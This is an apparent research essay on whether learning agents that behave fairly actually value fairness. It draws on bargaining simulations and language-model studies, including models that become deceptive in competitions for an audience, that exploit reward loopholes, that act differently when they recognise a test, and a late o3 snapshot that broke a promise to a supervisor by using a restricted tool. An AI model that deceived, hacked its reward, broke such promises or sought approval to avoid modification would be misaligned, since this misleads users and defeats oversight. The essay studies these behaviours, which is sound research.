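Self-interested learners can also work well as a group at one member's expense. *Optimal coordination of resource* (2025) models a bar that is worth visiting only when fewer than half of the agents go. Q-learners with good memories and enough patience can use the bar as efficiently as possible. Most settle into always going or always staying home, while a single agent keeps switching. Zheng and colleagues call this agent the "pathetic individual" in their review, because its switching benefits everyone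 except itself. Pairs of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma also sometimes earned very different amounts, especially when their memory and patience were close to the level where cooperation breaks down.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition gives a language model other ways to succeed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win in simulated markets, elections and social media. The reward depended on success with an audience, not on whether the models were honest.

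| Competition | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even when instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so disinformation on social media may have started from a low level even though it nearly tripled.

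This is evidence about honesty rather than fairness, because the models had nothing to divide. But it counts against the idea that competition alone makes agents considerate. In the ultimatum game, a responder can refuse a bad offer and the proposer loses money at once, whereas a reader who believes a false claim gives the model what it was trained to get. If the audience could discover the falsehood later and stop listening, the same kind of training might favour honesty, for the same reason that a patient responder gets half.

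Models can learn to exploit weaknesses even when they have no rival. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games, each with a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Why cooperation that pays is not yet a value

The simulations in *Decoding fairness* clearly show the difference between fair behaviour and fair values. Once a pair has settled on an even split, the responder occasionally lowers its demand to 30 percent by chance. It still gets half, because that is what the proposer is offering, so it has no incentive to raise its demand again. The proposer then tries offering 30 percent, finds that the responder accepts, and keeps 70 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that this usually happened when a proposer was offering half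 to a responder that would take less.

By comparison, an agent with the guilt weight of 0.6 from the orchard would value keeping 70 percent at 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46, because it would be 40 points ahead of the responder. It values the equal split at 50, so it keeps offering half even to a responder that would accept anything.

These learners came to behave fairly without coming to value fairness. It is odd to say that a table of 27 scores for each role values anything at all, but the scores clearly measure the agent's own expected share.

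The agents' patience, γ, is also a setting. An agent can be excellent at predicting the distant future and still want as much as possible soon, so the fact that capable agents plan ahead does not show that they will tend to have a high γ, as a defender of convergence might argue. Patience does not necessarily lead to fair outcomes either, because a patient proposer can hold firm as long as a patient responder can, as some of these proposers did.

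### Tests that separate useful fairness from valued fairness

To find out why an agent shares, an experimenter has to remove the benefits that sharing usually brings. An agent that has learned to offer half in repeated ultimatum games might be calculating the lowest offer its partner will accept, repeating a habit, or trying to make earnings equal. The table shows what each kind of agent would do in three new situations.

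| Change to the game | Calculating agent | Agent with a habit | Agent that values equal earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous round, with no later consequences | Offers the least that the partner will accept | Offers half | Offers half |
| The partner cannot refuse | Offers nothing | Offers half | Offers half |
| Each of 12 tokens is worth twice as much to the partner | Offers the least that the partner will accept | Offers 6 tokens | Offers 4 tokens |

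Only the last row distinguishes a habit from a value. Each token there is worth twice as much to the partner, so if the agent gives away 4 tokens and keeps 8, both sides earn the equivalent of 8. Splitting the tokens evenly, 6 each, would put the partner ahead by 12 to 6. Tests that only remove the partner's power can still expose a calculating agent, but passing them doesn't establish that an agent values fairness.

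An agent must also be able to notice what has changed. The agents in *Decoding fairness* see only the previous offer and demand, so they can't tell a single anonymous round from the first of a million. We therefore couldn't infer anything about their motives from an equal offer in a single anonymous round.

People can tell when fairness will be rewarded, and experiments with them give mixed results. In a trust experiment by Engle-Warnick and Slonim, experienced players trusted each other much less in games with a known number of rounds than in games that might always continue, so much of their trust evidently depended on expected rewards. But in the dictator game, most people give something to a partner who can't refuse, which a purely calculating player would not do.

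Telling a language model that its choice is anonymous and final does not reliably make the model believe it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants, which can make it look better or worse than it is. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

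### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training, and measured how much its behaviour changed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it does what it believes the grader rewards.

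They used snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

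The reversal matters because a model that learns only what the grader wants may conclude that everyone else wants it too. It would then follow the grader's preference even if it aimed to please the user. Training on documents also works better than stating the preference in a prompt, where a capable model may suspect a trap.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but cannot finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each copy broke the promise:

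| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy in the right-hand column kept its word 91 percent of the time, but most of that honesty depended on what the model believed about its grader. Someone who saw only that result might well have concluded that the model valued honesty.

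The method seems to measure what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified that party each time. But the result for o3 comes from a single training run, and the trend toward the grader was stronger in some tests than in others. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early snapshot broke fewer promises after reading them than the snapshot had before.

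An experimenter could test fairness in the same way. One copy of a model would learn that its grader rewards equal splits while its users want the largest possible share, and the other would learn the reverse. If the model split equally only when it believed its grader rewarded that, its fairness would be no more a value than the late snapshot's honesty was. If it split equally under both beliefs, a concern for fairness would be a much better explanation, though it could still be a habit.

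Even a model that follows its grader might seek approval only to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues point out that, while a grader is present, their measure does not distinguish these motives from wanting approval for its own sake. Approval therefore raises the same problem as fairness, because a model can seek either approval or an equal split as an end or as a means.

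### Can a useful habit become a value?

The best case for convergence here is that agents first share because it benefits them and later come to value sharing for its own sake. An agent that repeatedly meets the same partners does well by considering what they need. If training strengthens whatever internal processes preceded a reward, it could strengthen concern for partners as well as the habit of sharing, until the agent shares even when it gets nothing back.

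Part of this is well supported. A trait can spread in training without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to accompany things that are. *Trait hitchhiking* is the name for this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which tracks it with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

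Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is rewarded only for successful deals and begins half of its negotiations by thinking about what its partner needs. These negotiations succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If training strengthens each approach in proportion to its success, the considerate approach rises from 50 to 60 percent of negotiations. This increase of 10 percentage points equals the covariance between the considerate approach and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.5).

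In a simple simulated learner, traits that accompanied reward spread, and traits that accompanied failure declined. A trait that never appeared in the learner's actions could not spread, however useful it would have been. An agent therefore has to show some concern for others in its behaviour before training can strengthen that concern.

Agents can also end up pursuing something that accompanied their reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. If sharing had always accompanied reward, an agent might likewise acquire sharing as an aim. Trained behaviour can also spread beyond its original setting. After researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tests, they tested it on choices of coding style that had nothing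 to do with cheating. The proportion of those choices that depended on the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percent. Training in one kind of cooperation might have similarly broad effects.

However, the coin example gives no more reason to expect agents to value sharing than to expect them to value any other trait that accompanies reward. In repeated bargaining, an agent might instead come to value agreement, predictability or being liked. It may also think about a partner's needs without caring about the partner, since even a deceptive salesman has to know what his customers want.

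A bigger difficulty is that advanced agents train on many kinds of task. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an online essay, argues that training tends to produce mechanisms that are simple and useful everywhere, and that people might use this to select for nicer traits. This tendency would favour sharing if sharing were useful everywhere. But suppose sharing increases reward in 80 of an agent's 100 training environments and reduces it in the other 20. An agent that works out what each environment rewards, and does it, can succeed in all 100.

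Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to test arguments like this one quantitatively, because debate about how traits spread in reinforcement learning has been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. A plausible reason is that a skill tied to one environment gets less practice when training includes many others, while a general strategy gets practice in all of them. The o3 snapshots are consistent with the hypothesis, since o3 followed its grader more as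 training went on. They are only weak support, though, because that experiment did not compare varied training with narrow training.

If the hypothesis is right, more varied training would make an agent's fairness depend more on whether fairness is rewarded, rather than lead the agent to value fairness for its own sake. Sharing could still be useful in every environment an agent trains in, but that would be because somebody chose those environments or because the agent's world happens to contain only partners who can respond.

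Training won't necessarily produce reward-seeking either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several related motives may be about as plausible as wanting reward on the current task. Many different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. Which one emerges then depends partly on how likely each was to begin with, as Redwood Research also stresses in its model of how training selects patterns of thought.

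Language models have a better chance of valuing fairness than a Q-learner has, because they start with human ideas about it from their training text and fine-tuning. For the same reason, a fair language model is not a clean test of what learning from one's own reward produces. To separate the two influences, an experimenter could train some copies of a model in games where sharing increases their own reward and others in games where it doesn't, and compare how much each gives to a partner who can't refuse, at several stages of training. If the first group gave more and more, and stayed generous when its beliefs about what the grader rewarded changed, that would give some direct support to the idea that agents trained for their own success can come to value fairness.
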